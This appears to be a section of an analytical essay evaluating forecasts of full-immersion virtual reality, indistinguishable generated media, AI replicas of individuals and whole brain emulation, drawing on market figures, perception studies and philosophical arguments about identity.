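Virtual sound can almost pass for real. The shape of a person's head and ears changes each sound slightly depending on where it comes from, and software can copy those changes. In 2000, Erno Langendijk and Adelbert Bronkhorst measured these changes for individual listeners and played sounds that reproduced them through small earphones. The listeners could hardly tell these sounds from ones played by a loudspeaker. Consumer devices use measurements for an average ear, which work less well, but measuring an individual's ears is getting easier.

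Touch is much harder to reproduce because it involves the whole skin and the muscles. The best gloves press on the fingertips and can stop the fingers at the surface of a virtual ball, but they cannot stop the arm from passing through a virtual table. Only something anchored to the floor or a wall can push back with enough force. A full suit would also have to simulate warmth, wetness and texture.

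Smell has no equivalent of the three colors that a screen mixes to make all the others. The nose has about 400 types of receptor, so current devices carry a handful of ready-made scents in cartridges. They also have to clear each smell before releasing the next.

Balance is the hardest sense to fool from outside the body, because the limits are physical as much as technical. The inner ear detects rotation, acceleration and gravity. To reproduce exactly the feeling of a car accelerating at three-tenths of gravity for ten seconds, a machine would have to carry the wearer nearly 150 meters. Flight simulators tilt the cabin so that gravity feels like acceleration, but tilting cannot imitate weightlessness. Weak electric currents behind the ears produce a feeling of swaying, but it is far too crude to match a scene. Many people feel sick when they see motion that their inner ear does not detect.

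Kurzweil's nanobots would avoid all these problems by replacing the nerve signals, so his version of full immersion depends on the brain technology that is furthest behind.

### Falling headset sales and worlds made by AI

Buyers have been losing interest in existing headsets. Omdia's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in 1H26* (2026) counts 1.9 million headsets and display glasses shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, 38.7% fewer than a year earlier. Display glasses, most of which show a flat screen in front of the wearer, rose from 10.2% to 25.8% of shipments. These figures imply that headset shipments roughly halved, from 2.8 million to 1.4 million.

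Other firms measured smaller declines. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) shows VR shipments down 18% in the second quarter. IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026) shows the whole market up 5.1% in that quarter because it includes fast-selling display glasses, but its virtual- and mixed-reality categories together fell by about 23%. Some of the decline reflects prices rather than taste, since a worldwide shortage of memory chips raised headset prices. But TechRadar's *Is VR back from the dead?* (2026) describes a reviewer who tried to use Samsung's $1,799 headset daily for a week and whose neck gave out after a day and a half.

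These numbers are far below the half a billion people in the 2022 question. If a headset lasts four years and each user needs one, manufacturers would have to ship 125 million a year. Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments to fall 12 percent in 2026* gives an earlier Omdia forecast of 6.2 million for this year, which now looks too high. Even starting from 6.2 million, shipments would have to grow by 24% every year to reach 125 million in 2040. Smartphone shipments once grew faster than that, but they did so from the start, whereas headsets have already been on sale for a decade.

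The largest metaverse project has moved to phones. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 and made Horizon Worlds, a social world for its headsets, the center of its plans. NDTV's *Meta To Shut Down Horizon Worlds Virtual Reality Platform By June* reports that Horizon Worlds never attracted more than a few hundred thousand monthly users. In March 2026 Meta decided to remove it from headsets, but days later agreed to keep the older worlds there. Luna (2026), in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR*, reports that Meta announced in September that most worlds would move to Horizon Create, an app for making and playing mobile games.

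Lack of money did not hold virtual reality back. Meta's Reality Labs division had lost nearly $88 billion by the middle of 2026, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026), and it lost another $4.13 billion in the third quarter. KultureGeek's *Meta Quest* quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta will now release new VR devices only when it has major advances to offer. Roblox, a platform of user-made games that people mostly play on phones and computers, had more than 110 million daily users by mid-2025. Shared virtual worlds are very popular, but their users seem content to view them on ordinary screens.

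AI may remove one of the remaining obstacles, the cost of building worlds worth visiting. In August 2025 Google DeepMind presented Genie 3, which turns a written description into a scene that a user can walk around in. It predicts each new frame from the earlier frames and the user's movements, without a stored map of the place, and keeps the scene consistent for a few minutes. In November the start-up World Labs released a system that instead builds a lasting three-dimensional model, which people can open in a headset.

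Genie 3's image is 1,280 pixels wide, which is fewer than 12 pixels per degree when stretched across the Quest 3's field of view. Genie 3 also produces a new frame every 42 milliseconds, which is slow for a headset, where even short delays cause nausea. Faster chips should fix both problems well before 2040. Generated worlds will then offer almost endless places to visit, but they don't reproduce touch or the sense of balance.

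### Telling generated media from real media

Generated media can already pass for real on ordinary screens. In 2024, Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled results from 56 papers, with 86,155 participants in total, and found that people correctly told real material from fake 55.5% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

Newer experiments cover each kind of material. Katie Gray and colleagues at British universities tested ordinary people and "super-recognizers" (people exceptionally good at remembering faces). Microsoft researchers ran an online quiz with real and generated images of many kinds. Nadine Lavan and colleagues in London compared real voices with AI clones of particular speakers. Runway, a company that sells AI video tools, showed people 20 five-second clips, half of them made with its own tools. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California,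 San Diego, ran a Turing test in which each judge chatted by text with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person.

| Material | Size of study | Result | Result expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2025 | 664 people | Ordinary people spotted 31% of fakes, super-recognizers 41% | 50% |
| Images of all kinds, 2025 | About 12,500 people | 62% correct | 50% |
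| Cloned voices, 2025 | 80 voices | Listeners judged 58% of clones and 62% of real voices to be human | Equal percentages |
| Video clips, 2026 | 1,043 people | 57% correct | 50% |
| Five-minute text chats, 2025 | 284 people | Judges picked the real person 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 | 50% |

Someone who saw no difference would score about 50%, so a score of 31% means that generated faces looked more real than photographs. Generators tend to produce average, well-proportioned faces, which people find familiar. A lesson of about five minutes on typical flaws, such as odd hairlines or the wrong number of teeth, raised the scores to 51% for ordinary people and 64% for super-recognizers. Such lessons go out of date as the flaws disappear.

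In the Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was prompted to play a shy young person who used internet slang, but only 36% of the time without that role. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was taken for the human 23% of the time, so the judges were not just guessing. The test shows that a program can pass for a stranger in a short chat, but it is far easier than the version in Kurzweil's 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, in which three judges would each question every candidate for two hours.

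These studies have other limits. Runway had an interest in the outcome and could choose which kinds of scene to include. The participants knew that some of the material was fake. Most people scrolling through a feed don't know this, so they are probably worse at detecting fakes. But someone checking whether they are really talking to a friend can ask about years of shared memories, which a judge in an experiment can't do. Generators have improved since the studies, so scores would probably be even lower now.

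### Fooled by a picture, or fooled about having one

In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what appeared to be several colleagues, including the finance chief, and then transferred about $25 million on their orders. Every colleague on the call was a fake, and the employee mistook them for the real people while still knowing that they were images on a screen.

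The claim that virtual and physical reality will become indistinguishable requires that people sometimes be unable to tell whether they are looking at a display at all. A fake on a screen has to match only real video, which is an easy standard because even a genuine video call is flat, small, slightly blurred and without smell or touch. The studies above compared fakes only with real video. Participants could score 50% on such a test even if everyone always knew where their body was.

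One older experiment comes closer. In 2012 Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues in Japan gave 21 people a headset that showed the room around them through a camera, then switched from live images to a recording made earlier in the same room. All 21 believed that recorded events were happening in front of them. They knew they were looking at a display, but they lost track of what was real in the room, even though the equipment was far worse than today's.

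The trick worked because the chair, the air and the floor were real, and the headset only had to replace sight and sound. This suggests that people are more likely to be fooled by generated things in a real setting than by a complete artificial world. Someone who wears lightweight glasses all day might mistake a generated visitor or object for a physical one, at least until they try to touch it. In Pew Research Center's *Visions of the Internet in 2035*, the consultant Barry Chudakov predicted a similar blend, with digital spaces attached to physical ones everywhere. By 2040 this could be common for sight and sound, but extending it to all the senses would require either Kurzweil's nanobots or a technology nobody has proposed yet.

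### Whether virtual things are already real

David Chalmers argues in his 2022 book *Reality+* that virtual reality is genuine reality, and so he questions the contrast between virtual and real that the claim relies on. He also expects virtual worlds to become indistinguishable from the physical one within a century, rather than by 2030.

Chalmers identifies five things people mean when they call something real: it exists, it has effects, it does not depend on anyone's thoughts, it is roughly as it seems, and it is a genuine example of its kind, unlike a forged dollar. He argues that a virtual sword exists as a pattern of data in a computer. That pattern affects other patterns and what players see, and it stays in the computer when nobody is thinking about it. Experienced users know the sword is virtual, so they are under no illusion. Only the last test gives mixed results, because a virtual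 kitten is not a genuine kitten, but a conversation in VR is a genuine conversation and money earned there can be genuine money. Kurzweil made a similar point in his 2000 talk, when he called the telephone a century-old form of virtual reality and observed that nobody can escape an agreement by saying it was only on the phone.

The philosophers Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman argued in 2019 that this confuses a prop with the story people tell with it. Children who pretend that tree stumps are bears use real stumps as props, but there are no bears. A virtual dragon is likewise a fiction, and the data are the prop. Players say the dragon is huge and has wings, but no pattern of data is huge or has wings. In an online game, each player's computer may also hold a separate copy of the data, yet the players all talk about one dragon.

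Chalmers can answer that a stump does nothing bear-like unless the children imagine it, whereas the program makes the dragon attack whether or not anyone imagines it. The difference is real but shows only that the data have effects, which McDonnell and Wildman accept. Their objection seems right about virtual dragons and dinners, but it has little force against promises, friendships or work, which involve no make-believe.

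Even if Chalmers is right, virtual and physical things differ. In his view, a virtual house is as real as a brick one in several senses, but it vanishes if the company that runs the server shuts the server down.

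## Digital copies of people

To make a digital copy that could pass for a particular person, developers can instruct an AI to imitate what the person says and does, or scientists could scan the person's brain and run it as software. Imitations already exist and are sometimes accurate, but nobody has yet copied even a worm's brain well enough to reproduce everything the worm does.

### Replicas made from records

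Kurzweil made a chatbot of his father, Fredric, a musician who died in 1970. It answered questions with passages from the letters, lectures and essays Fredric had left. In a 2024 interview with the Guardian, Kurzweil said he planned a replica of himself based on much more material, and expected everyone to have that option in the late 2020s.

According to the news site Mind Matters (2025), his term "You 2" comes from a thought experiment in his 2024 book, which imagines copying a person and suggests that the copy probably isn't the original person. A chatbot built from letters is nowhere near an exact copy, so it raises only the simpler question of how well it imitates the person.

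In *Virtually Human* (2014), which has a foreword by Kurzweil, Rothblatt calls the posts, photos and messages that people leave online a "mindfile". Her publisher describes this as "essentially a back-up copy of your mind" and promises that software will soon make it conscious, though nobody has shown that software can do this.

A mindfile also leaves out most of what a backup would need. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent a plausible one, whereas a true copy of the brain would either remember the event or report that it could not.

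Collecting more records helps only up to a point. If people express about 10 bits per second, as Zheng and Meister estimated, a complete record of someone's waking behavior over 80 years would contain about 2 gigabytes. Estimates of the storage needed to copy a brain start at several thousand terabytes, millions of times as much. But much of that extra detail may never affect behavior, so a good imitation might need only a tiny part of it.

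Mourners have been among the first to use such replicas. In 2023, Anna Xygkou and colleagues published interviews with ten bereaved people who had used chatbots, some of them to simulate the person who had died. The chatbots helped them cope with grief, but that does not show that the imitations were accurate, since a mourner may want the replica to be convincing. Researchers can compare a replica's answers with those of the person it imitates only if that person is alive to answer the same questions.

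### Tests against living people

Park, Zou and colleagues made the best-known attempt in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 Americans about their life story and views on society. The researchers then created an "agent" for each person by giving a language model the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and telling it to answer as that person would. The agents and the people then took the same tests, including 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behavior.

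The participants took the tests again two weeks later because people don't answer surveys with perfect consistency. They repeated their own survey answers 81.25% of the time, and the agents matched the participants' original answers 68.85% of the time. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the main result of 0.85.

Random guessing would get 27% of the answers right, which is 0.33 on the same scale, so a score of 0.85 does not mean that the agents captured 85% of anyone's personality. Agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so the interview added 0.14. Most of this gain did not require the full two hours, since agents given a random 20% of the transcript still scored 0.79.

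The interviews helped less with predicting behavior. In five economic games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, agents based on interviews made errors about as large as agents given only demographic facts. The tests were also limited to surveys, games and short experiments. If a friend asked about a holiday they had taken with the person, the agent would have information about it only if it had come up in the interview.

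A larger test of such agents, also called "digital twins", had weaker results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, money and other subjects. They then compared each person with their twin in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article or apply for a certain job.

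| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no AI) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (AI answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answers were to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin's answer of 6 scores 0.83 if the person answered 5, so even random answers score fairly high. Adding hundreds of the person's answers to the demographic facts improved accuracy by only 0.002, too little to distinguish from chance.

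Correlation is the harder test because it shows whether the twins of people who gave unusually high answers also gave high ones. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. In an earlier test, the same twins matched people's answers 88% as often as people matched their own when asked again, but that test did not compare them with twins given only demographic facts. The contrast between the high match rate and the low correlation shows how a replica can get many answers right by giving the answers people in general would give.

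Newer models have done better. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 both interviews and survey answers. In a check on 200 participants, the agents' answers matched the person's 73% of the time and matched those of a generic agent, which knew nothing about the person, 64% of the time. The participants matched their own earlier answers 80% of the time. Agents given only demographic facts had resembled the generic agent more than the person.

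In psychology experiments, the improved agents still exaggerated the effects by a median factor of about five. In the economic games, they were no more accurate than predicting the average choice for everybody. The evidence therefore suggests that replicas can predict many of a person's stated opinions but do not yet reliably act as the person would.

### How to copy a brain

Whole brain emulation would not require guessing a person's memories from records. Researchers distinguish it from simulation, which only has to reproduce a system's outward behavior. An emulation also has to reproduce the internal causes of that behavior, at some chosen level of detail.

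Current methods involve three kinds of work:

1. While the animal is alive, researchers measure what its neurons do. They may make the neurons light up when active or record their electrical signals, and they may switch some neurons on or off to see which others respond.
2. After death, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometers (billionths of a meter) thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. AI traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. People then correct the errors, a step known as proofreading.
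3. They build a model with the same connections, adjust it until its activity matches the recordings, and link it to a real or simulated body.

The computing needed to emulate a brain depends on how much detail the emulation must include. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from general descriptions of mental processes down to quantum physics. Most experts at a workshop they held in 2007 expected a working emulation to need level 4, 5 or 6. The table gives the requirements for running a human brain in real time at these levels, with level 10 for comparison. The range of years reflects faster and slower trends in the price of computing. The last column recalculates the year from Epoch AI's figures for chip prices at the end of 2025 and growth of 49% a year.

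| Level | What the software tracks | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million, 2008 estimate | Recalculated year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | When each neuron fires and the state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019–2042 | 2030 |
| 5 | Also voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033–2068 | 2053 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of small molecules | 1 million | 10^25 | 2044–2087 | 2071 |
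| 10 | Every molecule | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111–2201 | 2175 |

A project with $1 billion to spend on chips could reach level 5 in about 2036. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is enough, and chip prices since then are consistent with this. These dates cover only the computer, and Kurzweil's forecast of uploading by the end of the 2030s also requires somebody to scan a human brain and turn the scan into a working model by then.

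Computing is already ahead of the data. Wenlian Lu and colleagues in China ran a network of 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. They estimated its connections from medical scans that divide the brain into cubes 3 millimeters wide, each containing a huge number of neurons, so the network did not reproduce any person's actual wiring.

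### From worms to mice

In 1986, after 15 years of work, biologists published the first wiring map of a whole nervous system, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. A map of a male's brain and nerve cord came out a year later.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a simulation. They gave every neuron the same simple rule for when to fire and used a single number to set the strength of all synapses. They adjusted that number until activating sugar-sensing neurons produced a realistic response in a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. The model then correctly predicted 91% of 164 experimental results, mainly about feeding and grooming.

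This success shows that wiring alone can explain a surprising amount. But the simulated brain is silent until someone activates it, whereas a living brain is always active. The simulation also leaves out learning and most of the chemicals that change a fly's mood and priorities. Other teams have built simulated flies that walk and fly convincingly, but they mostly used artificial neural networks trained to copy the movements. These simulations are closer to the chatbots than to emulations.

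The largest mouse project, MICrONS, covers a cubic millimeter of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. Researchers recorded roughly 75,000 neurons while the mouse was alive, then mapped the same tissue and found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Having both the recordings and the map lets them study how a neuron's connections relate to what it does. By January 2025, they had proofread just over 1,700 of the long fibers that carry neurons' signals.

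### The gap between a fly and a person

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's and 30 million times the volume. The table shows how these differences affect brain mapping, using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues. The last two rows are based on the assumption that mapping each neuron takes as much labor as it did in the FlyWire project and costs $100, roughly the cost per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

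| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume | 0.04 mm³ | About 450 mm³ | About 1.2 million mm³ |
| Image data at 10-nanometer resolution | 80 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | 2–2.8 billion terabytes |
| Largest volume imaged in enough detail | Whole brain | 1 mm³ (0.2%) | 1 mm³ (0.00007%) |
| Proofreading labor | 33 person-years | 16,500 person-years | 20 million person-years |
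| Cost at $100 per neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |

Even these figures are optimistic for people, because human neurons are much larger and more complicated. In the human sample, experts needed more than three and a half hours to correct each neuron, compared with about 19 minutes for a fly neuron. The first release contained only 104 proofread cells out of about 16,000.

AI can remove much of this labor. The newest tracing software makes at most about a tenth as many errors of the most important kinds, which lowers the cost of proofreading to about the cost of imaging. Compression can shrink the stored data by a factor of up to 128, to about 20 million terabytes for a human brain. But microscopes still have to image the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the best current machines. Scaled by volume,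 a human brain would take more than 100,000 machines over the same period.

Cost trends do not suggest a map of a human brain by 2040 either. The cost of mapping each neuron fell from about $16,500 for the worm to $100 for zebrafish larvae, halving about every five years since 1986. It would have to halve about thirteen more times for a human brain to be mapped for $1 billion. At the past rate, that would take until the 2090s. To reach that point by 2040, the cost would have to halve nearly every year.

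A faster scanning method could beat this trend. An Asian-Pacific group can already image a cubic millimeter of brain per minute with X-rays. At that rate, scanning a whole human brain would take a little over two years. The images are too coarse to show individual synapses, but chemically swelling the tissue first might make them visible. If AI speeds up research, a complete map of a mouse brain in the 2030s seems plausible. Mapping a human brain would require a further improvement of several thousandfold.

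### Why a wiring map is not enough

The roundworm is the best evidence that a map of a nervous system is not enough to produce an emulation. Four decades after the map of the worm's wiring was published, models based on it can crawl and respond to simple stimuli, but they cannot reproduce everything the animal does, including how it learns.

Part of the reason is that electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but little of its chemistry. If one neuron has twenty synapses onto another, a map records that number, but it does not directly show how strong their effect is, how that strength changes with use, or which receptors receive the signal. Modelers can often infer whether a synapse excites or inhibits, but they have to guess much of the rest.

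Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time and watched the others, covering more than 23,000 pairs. Signals often took routes other than those expected from the wiring map, because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they do not touch. *C. elegans* has hundreds of known pairings between such chemicals and their receptors.

Recordings of living brains could supply the missing numbers, but nobody has recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Even the million-neuron recordings in mice cover little more than 1% of the brain's neurons, and electrodes implanted in people reach far fewer. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that to emulate a mammal, researchers will have to infer what each neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules. They propose learning the rules for doing this in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure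 nearly everything, and then applying them to larger brains.

No one knows whether those rules would be accurate enough to copy an individual. A brain copied with small errors might still behave like a typical human being. But a copy of a particular person must also preserve that person's memories, which may be stored in synaptic strengths that current maps show poorly. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore treat an emulation with ordinary human abilities as an easier goal than one with a particular person's memories and skills.

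### Would a perfect copy be you?

Suppose scientists solve all these problems. Kurzweil (2002), in *How Can We Possibly Tell If It's Conscious?*, imagined a copy of himself called Ray 2 that has all his memories and convinces everyone who meets it that it is Ray. Someone could make the copy while he slept. He wrote that he "may beg to differ" if they then told him they no longer needed the original.

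The duplicate objection is that a copy of a person may not be that person. Kurzweil wrote in Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002) that "it would be hard to say that the copy is me", since he could still be there himself. The copy, Ray 2, would start with his memories, but he would feel nothing if someone pinched Ray 2. Mind Matters extends the objection to several people with one man's memories, arguing that they cannot all be him because one person cannot be several people at the same time.

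Gradual replacement, by contrast, suggests that you could survive the change to an artificial brain. If surgeons replaced one of your neurons with an artificial one that sent exactly the same signals, you would notice nothing and would surely still be you. If they replaced all 86 billion this way over several years, there would never be a moment when you seemed to die and someone else took over. Kurzweil finds this persuasive because the body already replaces most of its matter while its pattern continues. Yet the final result could be identical to Ray 2, the copy he hesitates to call himself.

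Each view of identity has a drawback. If a person is a pattern, anything with that pattern is that person, which leads to a contradiction when two things have it (the duplicate objection). One could add that a copy is that person only if nothing else has the pattern, but then whether you survive a scan would depend on whether a technician in another room had deleted your original, which seems irrelevant to who wakes up as the copy.

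If a person is instead a particular living brain, no copy is ever you, and replacing the brain gradually must kill you at some point, even though no single step seems to. Similarly, removing every grain from a heap of sand destroys the heap, even though removing any one grain doesn't seem to. So the fact that each step seems harmless cannot prove that you survive the whole process.

The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has your memories, character and intentions in the right way, rather than that they are strictly you. Two people could both meet this condition. On this view, a copy is worth caring about even if it is not strictly you. This would not comfort everyone, since a person facing a scan that destroys the brain may want to know whether they will wake up, not just whether someone like them will. In his 2010 paper on the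 singularity, David Chalmers favored gradual replacement as the safest method for someone who wants to survive uploading.

Passing for a person doesn't prove that a digital copy is that person. If the original and the copy were both alive, both could pass any test of memory and personality their friends devised, although at most one would be the person who existed before. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore list acceptance by other people, consciousness and continued identity as separate achievements, and focus on the technical goals that come before all three.

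Consciousness raises a similar problem. An imitation trained on someone's messages can produce statements about having feelings because the messages contain them, although nothing like a brain generates the words. An emulation would provide better evidence, because it would process information as the original brain did. The copy would be conscious if consciousness depends only on that processing, but even a perfect emulation might have no experiences if consciousness depends on something specific to living tissue. It would still say that it was conscious, because the causes that made the original person say so would produce the same words in the copy.
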